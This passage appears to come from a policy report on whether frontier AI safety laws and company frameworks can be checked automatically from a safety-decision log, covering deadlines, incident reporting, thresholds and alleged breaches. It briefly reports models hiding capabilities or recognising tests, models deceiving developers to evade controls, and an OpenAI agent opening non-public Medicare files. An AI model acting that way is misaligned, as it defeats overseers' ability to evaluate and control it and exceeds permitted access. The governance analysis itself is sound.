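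| Duty | Start event | End event | Permitted interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report (three states) | Deployment of a new or substantially modified model | Publication of the report | None; the report must appear before or with the deployment |
| Changed framework (three states) | Material modification | Publication of the new text with a justification | 30 days |
| Framework review (three states) | Previous review | Next review | "At least once per year" |
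| Summary of risks from internal use (three states) | Previous summary | State receives the next one | Three months, or another reasonable schedule |
| Framework access (EU) | Company confirms the framework or an update | AI Office has the unredacted text | 5 business days |
| Model Report (EU) | Company places the model on the market | AI Office has the report | None, or up to 15 business days under conditions |
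| Changed Model Report (EU) | Company confirms the update | AI Office has the new report | 5 business days |
| Regular update for the most capable models (EU) | AI Office receives the previous report | AI Office receives the update | 6 months, with exceptions |
| Audit report (Illinois, from 2028) | Company receives the auditor's report | Company publishes a summary and a redacted copy | 30 days |

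Of the rules in these laws, the transparency report requirement comes closest to one that a program can check at release. The report describes the model and its intended uses, and a large developer must include summaries of its risk assessments. A system card can serve as the report if it contains the required information.

SB 53 also defines deployment more clearly than OpenAI's framework does. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. In the earlier example, the developer used the model internally from 1 June, gave twenty companies a preview from 10 June and released the model generally on 1 July. The internal use does not count as deployment. If the twenty companies used the preview in their ordinary business, the report was due by 10 June, but if they were mainly testing the model, it was due by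 1 July. The log could record the purpose of the preview, but a program would have to rely on the developer's description.

It's harder to decide whether a later checkpoint is a "substantially modified version" that needs its own report. SB 53 leaves this partly to developers, whose frameworks must describe how they decide. If a framework set a numerical criterion, such as a 10% increase in training compute, a program could apply it. Otherwise the verdict for a modified model released without a new report is *undetermined*.

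A "material modification" of the framework is similarly hard to identify. If the log holds a hash of each text, a program can list every change and count the days until publication, but it can't tell whether a reworded sentence is material. A person would have to read each of the nine silently replaced files that Zhu found. A developer would break the 30-day limit only by working under changed rules for more than 30 days before publishing them, and outsiders would have no record of when it started.

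Even a yearly interval can be ambiguous. A company that reviewed its framework in January 2026 and again in December 2027 would have reviewed it once in each calendar year, but 23 months apart. A program checking for a review "at least once per year" would pass the company if it counted calendar years, but fail it if it allowed at most 12 months between reviews.

The Code's deadlines for updating the Model Report are precise in some cases and vague in others. If a company deliberately changes a model already on the market, it must finish the update before making the change available. For other triggers, such as a serious incident, the update is due "within a reasonable amount of time". The six-month update has three exceptions: the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed, a more capable model will be on the market in less than a month, or the model counts as "similarly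 safe or safer" than a reference model. A program can detect that six months have passed without an update, but someone must rule out all three exceptions before the verdict can be *broken*.

From 2028, Illinois law requires a large developer to "annually retain" an independent auditor and to publish the results within 30 days of receiving the report. The law sets no deadline for the auditor to deliver the report, so a slow audit could delay the start of the 30-day period for a long time. The audit covers only the law's section on frameworks and transparency. Incident-reporting deadlines are in a different section, so the auditor need not test them, except perhaps where the developer's own framework repeats them.

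### When does the clock start for an incident?

All three states use nearly the same definition of a critical safety incident. It covers theft of or tampering with a model's parameters that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

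| Rules | Start event | End event | Permitted interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Developer discovers the incident | Report to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York | Developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has | Report to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Illinois | Developer learns facts sufficient for such a belief | Report to the emergency management agency and the attorney general | 72 hours |
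| All three states, imminent danger | Developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Disclosure to an appropriate authority | 24 hours |
| EU, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | Initial report to the AI Office | 2 days |
| EU, serious cybersecurity breach | Same | Same | 5 days |
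| EU, death of a person | Same | Same | 10 days |
| EU, serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | Same | Same | 15 days |

SB 53 doesn't define "discovering". A developer might discover an incident when an automated alarm goes off, when an employee reads the alarm, or when managers conclude that the event fits the legal definition. Some events become critical safety incidents only later. If someone steals a model's parameters in March and uses them to cause a death in June, there is no critical safety incident to discover until June.

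An invented example shows how much the wording matters. An employee reads an alarming report about a model on Tuesday at 15:00. A committee determines on Friday at noon that a critical safety incident has occurred, and the company notifies the state on Monday at 10:00. The notice comes 70 hours after the committee's decision but 139 hours after the employee read the report.

In Illinois, the company would be late if Tuesday's report contained enough facts to support a reasonable belief. The New York law is less clear because it joins its two starting points with "or". If the earlier one counts, the result is the same as in Illinois. If the company may use either, it met the deadline with two hours to spare.

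Some deadlines, such as the one in Anthropic's 30-day promise about internal models, start when the company makes a formal determination. This start event suits a program best because a log can record its exact time, but the company can postpone it. A deadline that starts when staff learn enough facts is harder to postpone, but a person has to examine what the staff knew on each day and decide when it was enough.

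Checking the European deadlines also requires judging the kind of harm, because the time allowed depends on it. Suppose a model is involved in a cyberattack that shuts down a power station, and its developer reports this after four days. The report is late if the disruption was "serious and irreversible", but on time if the event was only a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code also allows for "exceptional circumstances", which it does not specify.

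Kodama and Chen describe a duty to send further reports on an unresolved incident at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. A program can easily check the four-week interval, but the 60-day period starts only when someone decides that the incident is resolved.

A federal deadline may also replace a state one. California can designate a federal reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict as its own. A developer that declares it intends to follow that rule then satisfies SB 53's incident duties by complying with it. A monitor would need each developer's declaration to know which deadline to test.

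### The Medicare dates

When the start of a deadline period is uncertain, a program can sometimes still reach a verdict by counting from the earliest and latest plausible start dates. If the report is on time even when counting from the earliest date, the company met the deadline. If it is late even when counting from the latest date, the company missed it. Otherwise, the verdict is *undetermined*.

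On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

| Possible start | Days until 10 September |
|---|---|
| The agent opened the files, 18 June | 84 |
| OpenAI learned of it, if on 1 August | 40 |
| OpenAI learned of it, if on 31 August | 10 |

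None of the incident deadlines above starts with the event itself, so the relevant range is 10 to 40 days. A deadline of 72 hours, two days or five days would have passed whichever day in August OpenAI learned of the access. A ten-day deadline would have been long enough only if OpenAI learned on 31 August, and a 15-day deadline only if it learned on or after 26 August. Time zones could shift these results by a day, since Canberra was 17 hours ahead of San Francisco.

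These figures only illustrate the arithmetic and do not show that any of the four sets of rules applied to the incident. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, and opening non-public files does not by itself meet California's definition of a critical safety incident. The end event used here, telling the Australian government, also differs from reporting to a Californian office or the AI Office.

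Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had adopted voluntary disclosure targets of six and twelve business days. OpenAI adopted them after it had learned of the Medicare access, but the dates in that case can still show how such targets work. Counting from 31 August, the starting date most favourable to OpenAI, it took seven business days to tell the government, excluding weekends and the US Labor Day holiday on 7 September. It would therefore have missed a six-day target. It would have met a twelve-day target if it had learned of the access on or after 24 August, or 25 August on a calendar without the US holiday. A program that tests such a target therefore needs as inputs both the event that starts the count and the country whose holidays apply.

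### Which tests could an outsider run?

An outsider needs both dates to test a deadline, and the laws make public only some of the documents that might contain them.

| Filing | Who can read it |
|---|---|
| State transparency reports | Everyone, with possible redactions |
| Changed frameworks and their justifications under state law | Everyone, with possible redactions |
| Illinois audit reports | Everyone can read the summary and redacted copy |
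| Incident reports to the states | The authorities; exempt from public-records requests |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | The authorities; exempt from public-records requests |
| Model Reports and unredacted frameworks under the EU Code | The AI Office, unless the company chooses to publish them |
| Incident reports under the EU Code | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

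Transparency reports are the easiest to test from outside. They must give the model's release date, and anyone who saves a copy on that day can show that the report was already public. But an outsider may not know about an earlier limited preview, so a report published on the day of the general release could still have been late.

Outsiders can't test whether summaries of internal risks arrive on time. The summaries are confidential, and they may follow a schedule other than the three-month default. In California the developer sets this schedule and informs the state in writing, while in New York the state's office must agree to it. An outsider who learned the dates of two filings still couldn't tell whether the second was late without seeing the schedule.

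The states will publish some information about incidents, but only in anonymised and combined form. California's first annual report is due from 1 January 2027, New York's from 1 January 2028 and Illinois's by 1 January 2029. These reports could show how many incidents a state reviewed without revealing which developer reported one late.

Even the authorities may lack the date they need to check whether a report was on time. The California Legislature requires the reporting system to collect the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. It doesn't list the date of discovery, when the 15-day period starts. New York and Illinois likewise ask for the date of the incident, and the European Commission asks for its start and end dates but not for the date the developer became aware of its model's involvement. An authority can ask for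 more, but a test based only on the listed items would return *undetermined* for many reports.

An "incident discovered" entry in a safety-decision log would supply a candidate for the missing date. The entry would be most useful if the company made it at the time, before anyone knew whether the incident was reportable. The Code gives a related reason to track such information early, which is that it may be scattered, overwritten or lost by the time a developer becomes aware of a serious incident.

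The Code also provides that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which could encourage companies to record problems promptly. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, notes that it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

Searches up to December 2026 found no published penalty or lawsuit over SB 53's deadlines, and no published sanction over the EU Code's. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has alleged breaches of SB 53, however. Many of the relevant filings are confidential, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence that developers met the deadlines.

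The rules are also new. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) dates the start of the Commission's powers to enforce the underlying EU rules to 2 August 2026. New York and Illinois can't yet penalise breaches because their laws have not taken effect.

An outsider who finds a missed deadline in California can't sue for the penalty, because only the attorney general can. New York and Illinois also leave these penalties to their attorneys general. Both states allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, depending on severity.

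One penalty in the two newer laws depends more directly on dates. Each state requires large developers to file a statement identifying the company, its main owners and its contacts. Developers must renew it every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, or sooner if the information materially changes. After notice and a hearing, the state can charge a developer $1,000 for each day without the required statement. Both states will publish a list of the developers that have filed, so an outsider could at least notice if a company is missing.

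## Which obligations cannot be tested, and can they be rewritten?

Obligations that a program can't fully test from a log fall into six classes. The examples in the table come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Frontier Governance Framework.

| What a program can't decide | Current clause | What a log can show |
|---|---|---|
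| Whether a model has crossed a capability threshold | OpenAI counts a model as Critical for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help | When OpenAI reached its conclusion |
| Whether an evaluation drew out the model's full ability | Anthropic promises significant effort in investigating the case for risk | Which tests and methods Anthropic used |
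| Whether safeguards suffice | Anthropic promises protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as those it introduced in 2025 | Which safeguards were active, and their test results |
| Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | OpenAI won't deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risk | Who accepted the risk, and when |
| Whether the company has broken a duty with no date | Anthropic will "regularly" brief the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The date of each briefing |
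| Whether an exception applies | OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | Whether OpenAI announced the change |

Duties with no date are the easiest to rewrite. No log can prove a breach of them as currently worded, but Anthropic could replace "regularly" with "every three months", since it already updates its board quarterly on reports of possible breaches of the policy.

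Acceptable risk is probably the hardest standard to define. Two people who agree on every test result may still disagree about how much risk a model's benefits justify. Anthropic must explain in each Risk Report whether it believes the benefits justify the risks, but a program can check only that the explanation is there.

### The Astra finding

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its model Astra had Critical capability for cyberattacks. On 1 September it classified the model as Critical. A safety-decision log would record these as two risk findings. The entries would show when OpenAI reached each conclusion, but not when Astra became capable of such attacks, which may have been weeks before the first finding.

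Checkpoint hashes would narrow down the possible explanations a little. If both findings concerned the same checkpoint, OpenAI had either learned more about the model or given it better tools. If the hashes differed, further training between the findings might have added the capability.

The date matters because the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during a Critical model's development as well as before its release. If OpenAI had a hypothetical 14-day limit for putting them in place, the deadline would be 21 August counting from the first finding and 15 September counting from the second. If the period started when the model gained the capability, nobody could calculate the deadline.

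A framework could remove part of this uncertainty by treating a threshold as crossed unless the company has recorded a finding that rules this out. A finding of "cannot rule out" would then trigger the same duties as a finding of "Critical".

Anthropic took a related step with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. One of its thresholds at the time was whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore also relied on a promise to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Someone still has to judge what "clearly" means, but comparing two models is easier than deciding whether one could do a researcher's job.

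### Abilities that a test can miss

Solving a task in an evaluation shows that a model has the ability, but a model that fails may still have it if the testers did not draw it out. In 2024 Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out abilities. These included chain-of-thought prompting (the model writes out its reasoning before answering) and best-of-N (the model makes several attempts and the testers keep the best). Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models. If its policy had required these techniques and a log had recorded which ones each test used, a program could have found the omission.

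A model might also hide an ability. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that tests of a model's behaviour can't rule this out, because a model that hides something during testing leaves the same record as one with nothing to hide. They want testers to examine the model's internal activity too, for example with probes for signs of deception. But they consider such methods too immature to be enough on their own, and outside verifiers usually lack the access to use them.

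Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists similar problems among its limitations. The company's models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and they might recognise tests more often than it thinks.

### A threshold with a number in it

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends partly on a forecast, although including a number makes it look more objective. The doubled rate of progress described earlier counts only if the trend also seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Models that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost would also meet the threshold.

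Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which multiplies effective scale by 9. At double the rate, one year would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81.

Calculating the rate requires choosing a measure of progress, and the choice greatly affects the result. On 5 November 2026, METR published a study of Anthropic's internal research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. But Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising only 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Anthropic's threshold refers to overall capabilities because doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress.

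The baseline is also uncertain. METR used the rate before October 2025, while Anthropic's policy calls for two baselines, both for progress made without significant help from AI. One is the fastest progress the company has seen over at least three generations of models. The other is the progress it would expect without that help, which nobody can observe because Anthropic's researchers do use AI.

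The result also depends on which models are included. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Outsiders can't repeat that calculation without the unreleased models' scores.

Even after all these choices, METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could be well below two or well above it. Someone must then judge how much of the speed-up came from automation. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as writing that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the study and the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

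Anthropic's 10 November finding that it had met the threshold rested partly on its expectations of future models. A log can record those expectations, but it can't show whether they were reasonable.

### Exceptions that depend on competitors

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. A program could look for the public acknowledgement. The other conditions require judgment, and some require information about the other developer that OpenAI's log wouldn't contain.

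Anthropic changed its own exception in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still implied the pause commitment described earlier, but GovAI points out that a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protections. The first version of the policy had reserved this kind of exception for an "extreme emergency".

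Version 3.0 dropped the general commitment. Anthropic now promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, and Anthropic will delay until its own match them. The company acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

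Suppose a log showed that Anthropic found a model had crossed a threshold and lacked the required safeguards, then released it. Under version 2.2, this would have been a breach unless the exception applied. Under version 3.4, a monitor could not establish a breach from these entries without evidence about Anthropic's competitors.

### Rules, standards and open texture

Much of this difference is the one legal theorists draw between rules and standards. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow distinguishes the two by when someone decides what the law requires. A rule settles this before people act, while a standard leaves it to a court or agency afterwards. A ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. The distinction is a matter of degree. Anthropic's twofold test has a number, like the speed limit, but the company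 decides much of what that number means when it makes the assessment.

According to Kaplow, a rule takes more effort to write than a standard because the lawmaker has to work out the right answer in advance. A standard takes more effort each time someone has to apply it or predict how a court will. Rules are therefore better suited to frequent, similar acts, and standards to rare or varied ones.

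This helps explain why certificates have so many rules that a program can test. Authorities issue hundreds of millions of them, so it's worth deciding in advance exactly which fields they need. A developer releases only a few frontier models a year, and their risks differ, so a standard such as "sufficient safeguards" may be reasonable. But Kaplow assumes in his comparison that a court or agency will apply the standard, whereas under a voluntary framework the developer usually applies it to itself.

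Even an exactly worded rule can require judgment. H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961) discusses a rule against bringing vehicles into a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it doesn't settle whether a child's electric toy car counts. Hart calls this uncertainty at the edges of a rule "open texture". He says it arises because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they want in cases they never considered.

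Anthropic ran into both problems with its twofold test. The original wording, from February 2026, referred to compressing two years of progress into one. In April the company explained that it meant progress in capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed constant. The threshold is supposed to detect when AI progress begins to speed up further AI progress. Anthropic also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

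A drafter can make a standard testable by deciding more in advance or by specifying who will decide later. Each of the next three subsections gives a rewrite of the clause "Deploy a model only if its safeguards are sufficient."

### Replacing the judgment with a number

The company could require a test in which at most 1% of attempted jailbreaks succeed. With `x` as the percentage, a breach would be

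```
deploy(c) AND NOT ONCE
  (EXISTS x. attack_test(c,x) AND x <= 1)
```

This catches an untested model as well as one that failed every test. But a company could fail nine of ten tests and still pass the check, because one good result is enough to satisfy the formula. The rule would have to specify which test counts, for example the latest one, and require the log to include every test.

The 1% success rate doesn't show whether the people attacking the model in the test were as skilled as real attackers, or whether 1% is low enough. The same rate might be harmless if the attacks produce insults but disastrous if they produce help with biological weapons.

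Some obligations depend on numbers that can't be measured. In 2024 Anthropic reported that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer its policy then required, and that its techniques couldn't predict the buffer with confidence. It had used rough predictions instead.

A strict numerical threshold can also produce a result that the company itself rejects. If Anthropic's threshold had required METR's best estimate to reach two, the estimate of 1.9 would have fallen short, but Anthropic determined five days later that its actual threshold had been crossed. A rule based on the upper end of the interval, 2.8, would have matched Anthropic's determination, while one based on the lower end, 1.5, would not. Which end to use depends on whether a false alarm is worse than a missed crossing.

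Numbers may be more useful for triggering a full review than for deciding whether a model is dangerous. For example, a framework could require a review whenever the best estimate passes 1.5. A program could test whether the review took place, and no one would have to claim that danger begins at 1.5.

### Recording a named person's judgment

The company could instead require its safety officer to sign a finding that the safeguards are sufficient before the model's release:

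```
deploy(c) AND NOT ONCE
  (EXISTS s. sufficient(c,s) AND inrole(s,"safety officer"))
```

The predicate `sufficient` now means only that person `s` has signed an entry saying the safeguards are sufficient. A program can check who signed, for which checkpoint, and whether the signature came before the release. If the entry also includes a hash of the evidence, nobody can later replace the evidence unnoticed.

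The finding must come first, so the company can't gain time by postponing it. In this respect the rewritten obligation is stronger than a deadline that starts when the company makes a determination, like Anthropic's 30-day limit for analysing risky internal models.

Anthropic already uses part of this approach for its Risk Reports, but not for each release. GovAI suggests that the company could, with relatively little burden, require board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level. That would come close to the simple pre-release approval rule that the current policy lacks.

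The signature can't show whether the judgment was right or honest. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause, which would have been extremely damaging to the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. Requiring a signature does not remove that pressure, but it does at least identify who was responsible if an incident later casts doubt on the finding.

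### Requiring an outside reviewer's verdict

A third version requires a signed verdict from outside the company:

```
deploy(c) AND NOT ONCE
  (EXISTS v. adequate(c,v) AND independent(v))
```

A program can check that the verdict exists, whether it is favourable and when the reviewer signed it. It can also partly check whether the reviewer is `independent`. Anthropic bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company, or with family members, romantic partners or housemates there, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. A log could hold the reviewer's declarations and the Trust's approval. But Anthropic also wants reviewers to have incentives to be candid, and a person would have to assess that.

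The clause must specify exactly what the reviewer is signing. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, despite having doubts about the early warning threshold. METR would therefore have signed a statement that the risk was low, but not one ruling out that the models had crossed the threshold.

Timing is another difficulty, since METR published its review 113 days after 15 July. If a rule required such a verdict before release, Anthropic would have had to give METR earlier access or postpone the release. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for independent evaluators inside companies with access similar to employees'. He also wants mandatory outside testing and regulators who can block a model's release, training or internal use.

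The public may have to take the reviewer's verdict on trust. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data but could redact what METR published. METR was allowed to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any of its findings depended heavily on the redacted material. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's wider study harder for others to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster.

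Reviewers can be wrong or biased, too. Homewood and colleagues warn that auditors who want to keep a large client may be too lenient. They also expect reviewers will sometimes have to report that they can't determine whether a company complied.

### Three ways to assess compliance

Before reviewers can assess whether a company follows its safety framework, they have to turn its commitments into something they can grade. Homewood and colleagues describe three options:

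1. **Grade the commitments as written.** The reviewer gives each one a pass or fail, or a degree of compliance. This is cheap and the results are easy to understand, but vague commitments remain open to interpretation.
2. **Translate them into controls.** The company breaks each commitment down into objectives and lists specific measures for achieving them. The reviewer then tests a random selection of these measures. This gives clearer guidance but costs more, and the controls may be hard to adapt to new risks.
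3. **Grade the maturity of the processes.** The reviewer rates each process on a scale, typically with five levels, and the company complies if it reaches the target level, often the third. This encourages steady improvement but is expensive, and companies seldom use it to assess compliance.

One of their examples lists five controls for keeping a safety case accurate after deployment. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The controls are two designated monitors, a procedure for escalating incidents, a system for sorting user feedback, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release. The reviewer answers yes or no for each.

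Controls like these suit a safety-decision log. A program could easily check that the quarterly reviews and the meetings took place. But a company could have all five controls and still have an inaccurate safety case if the people at the meetings overlooked something.

The maturity scale comes closer to measuring quality. One task it grades is forecasting when models will reach capability thresholds. A company at the lowest level makes few or no forecasts. At the third level, it makes them consistently and uses them in its decisions. At the highest level, its forecasts are as accurate as those of the best human forecasters, and the reviewer can recalculate the accuracy scores. Most of these grades require judgment, but a program could recalculate the scores if the log held each dated forecast and the eventual outcome.

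Homewood and colleagues suggest grading the commitments as written for a minimal review and using controls for more ambitious reviews. None of their suggested packages includes the maturity scale.

### Should developers fix their commitments in advance?

One argument for fixed commitments is that evading them can damage a company's reputation. Anyone with the relevant log entries can test a date or a number, and the company can't get around it by reinterpreting a word like "adequate". To escape the commitment, it has to break it or change the text, and outsiders can notice either. GovAI thinks the old pause commitment made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to a company's reputation, and that dropping it makes such a release more likely.

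Commitments that are hard to meet can also get results. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to certain jailbreaks without something very like the old policy. The work required many teams with other priorities to cooperate, and a public commitment gave them a shared goal. But he doesn't think the commitment had to be ironclad to work.

Karnofsky argues for version 3.0 on the grounds that early commitments can fit later conditions badly. Anthropic concentrated on protecting its models' parameters from theft, including by limiting how fast data could leave its systems, and he worries that it neglected many smaller security improvements as a result. The next level of safeguards was generally understood to require protection against state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without pausing development, possibly for years,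 or putting security ahead of almost everything else. He thinks it would be a mistake for Anthropic to slow down like this while its competitors carried on.

He also argues that evidence about risk may stay ambiguous for a long time. Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. More than nine months later, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A pause based on such evidence might look to others like a false alarm.

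In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reports that Nathan Calvin included the loss of the unilateral commitments in a list of nine criticisms of Anthropic. Amodei replied with a list of costly things the company had done for safety, such as delaying its model Mythos. On 30 November 2026 he announced another delay, of at least six weeks, in training the next frontier model, and said that no safety incident had prompted it.

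This delay shows that a company can slow down without a fixed commitment to do so. But version 3.4 of the policy sets no date or condition that would have let a program check whether the delay was required, so a log would not have shown a breach if Anthropic had started training in November as planned.

Karnofsky's objections apply mainly to commitments about particular safeguards and capability levels. They are weaker against a rule that someone must approve a model before its release, because that rule doesn't dictate the safeguards. But a procedural rule can still do harm if it is too strict. Anthropic found that requiring evaluations every three months led teams to test often instead of thoroughly, so it extended the interval to six months.

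Developers might also satisfy the test but neglect its purpose. Karnofsky expects this especially when the people who have to carry out a requirement think it is unreasonable. A team that must log a jailbreak test before each release could choose an easy test, much as certificate authorities could learn to pass the lints while neglecting larger problems.

The usual proposal is to have a human reviewer decide what the logs can't settle, such as whether the jailbreak test was hard enough. This works if the reviewer has enough access and an expert could find the answer. It works less well for hidden abilities, because the reviewer may see the same misleading test results as the company.

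Human review can also gradually make a framework more testable. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers list the commitments that were too vague to assess, so that the company can define them more precisely in the next version. They also recommend replacing optional clauses with conditional ones. For example, Anthropic's 2025 policy said the company "may" ask outside experts for advice before its final decisions. If the policy stated when the company must ask, a program could at least check whether it had done so.

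## What do the alleged breaches so far show?

In most of the alleged breaches that have become public, the developer and its critics agree on what happened but disagree about what the rule required, so a log would settle few of these arguments. It would help more when outsiders didn't know when something happened, or that it had happened at all.

### Anthropic's self-report of 2024

In October 2024 Anthropic published the results of its first review of how well it had followed its Responsible Scaling Policy. It listed four lapses, only one of which was purely about dates, and thought all four posed minimal risk.

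These are the evaluations mentioned earlier, which Anthropic finished three days after its three-month interval ended. Applying the deadline formula from the invented log to two "evaluation completed" entries would have revealed the delay. Anthropic didn't give the dates, but counting the interval as 90 days instead of three calendar months would shift the deadline by at most two days, so the evaluations were late either way.

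Whether Anthropic broke the rule depends on whether it had three months to start the next set of evaluations or to finish it. A commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a blog post about the revision that followed, read the old policy as requiring Anthropic to complete each set within three months of completing the last. The commenter found this awkward, since a company may not know in advance how long its tests will take. If Anthropic only had to start the next set in time, it may have kept the rule. Checking this would require a log that records when testing started as well as when it finished.

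Anthropic explained that its teams had used the extra days to get better results from the tests. That may be a good reason for the delay, but it doesn't affect whether the deadline was missed.

Anthropic then adopted a longer interval. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the new rule, which refers to "six months of accumulated post-training enhancements", meaning improvements made after a model's main training. It isn't obvious which day such a period starts on, so the new interval may be harder to test than the old one.

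Another lapse involved the tasks used to measure whether a model could work autonomously. The old policy named some placeholder tasks, and Anthropic used different ones without first changing the policy. If each evaluation entry named its test, a program could compare that name with the list in the version in force and report any mismatch. But it couldn't determine whether the mismatch was a breach. Anthropic says that the policy was ambiguous about whether changing the tasks required updating the text, and that the new tasks measured the intended ability better.

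The timestamps of log entries would not reveal the two remaining lapses, which were the missing techniques for drawing out a model's abilities and the evaluations not designed for the sixfold buffer. Anthropic's internal Capability Report had disclosed the missing techniques. A log entry with the hash of that report would prove what the company had written at the time, but someone would have to read the report to find the problem.

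The buffer is the hardest of the four to assess. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a shorter account for a general audience, leaves it out of the examples of lapses and says the company's evaluation methodology "still showed we were sufficiently far from the thresholds". In the longer account, Anthropic is more cautious about its rough predictions. It considers the risk minimal for now, while capabilities improve fairly smoothly with scale, but accepts that it may need quantitative predictions later. An expert with access to the test results would have to judge whether rough predictions justify the word "sufficiently".

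Anthropic concluded from the review that its policies needed more flexibility and that it needed a better process for tracking compliance. Better tracking would produce the log entries that a monitor needs, but more flexible policies would leave fewer precise rules to check them against.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed condition

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first launch the company treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon accused OpenAI of releasing the model without some of the safeguards this level requires.

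These safeguards protect against misalignment, which here means a model working against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving the developer or hiding what it can do. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI lists them among the requirements for models with High cyber capability. The safeguards must meet the company's High standard "for large-scale internal deployment".

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that a model needs these safeguards only if it combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over long periods. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card.

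The framework gives each side some support. OpenAI set out the rule in a table with one column for the risk and another for the required safeguards. The risk column mentions long-range autonomy, in a passage about models that could bypass controls such as monitoring, but the safeguards column doesn't include it as a condition. Someone who reads only the safeguards column will conclude that High cyber capability is enough to require the safeguards. OpenAI can answer that a safeguard is needed only where the risk it addresses exists.

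Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post about the 2025 text, supports his reading. It describes cybersecurity as the only category "that triggers safeguards against misalignment", without mentioning autonomy as a further condition.

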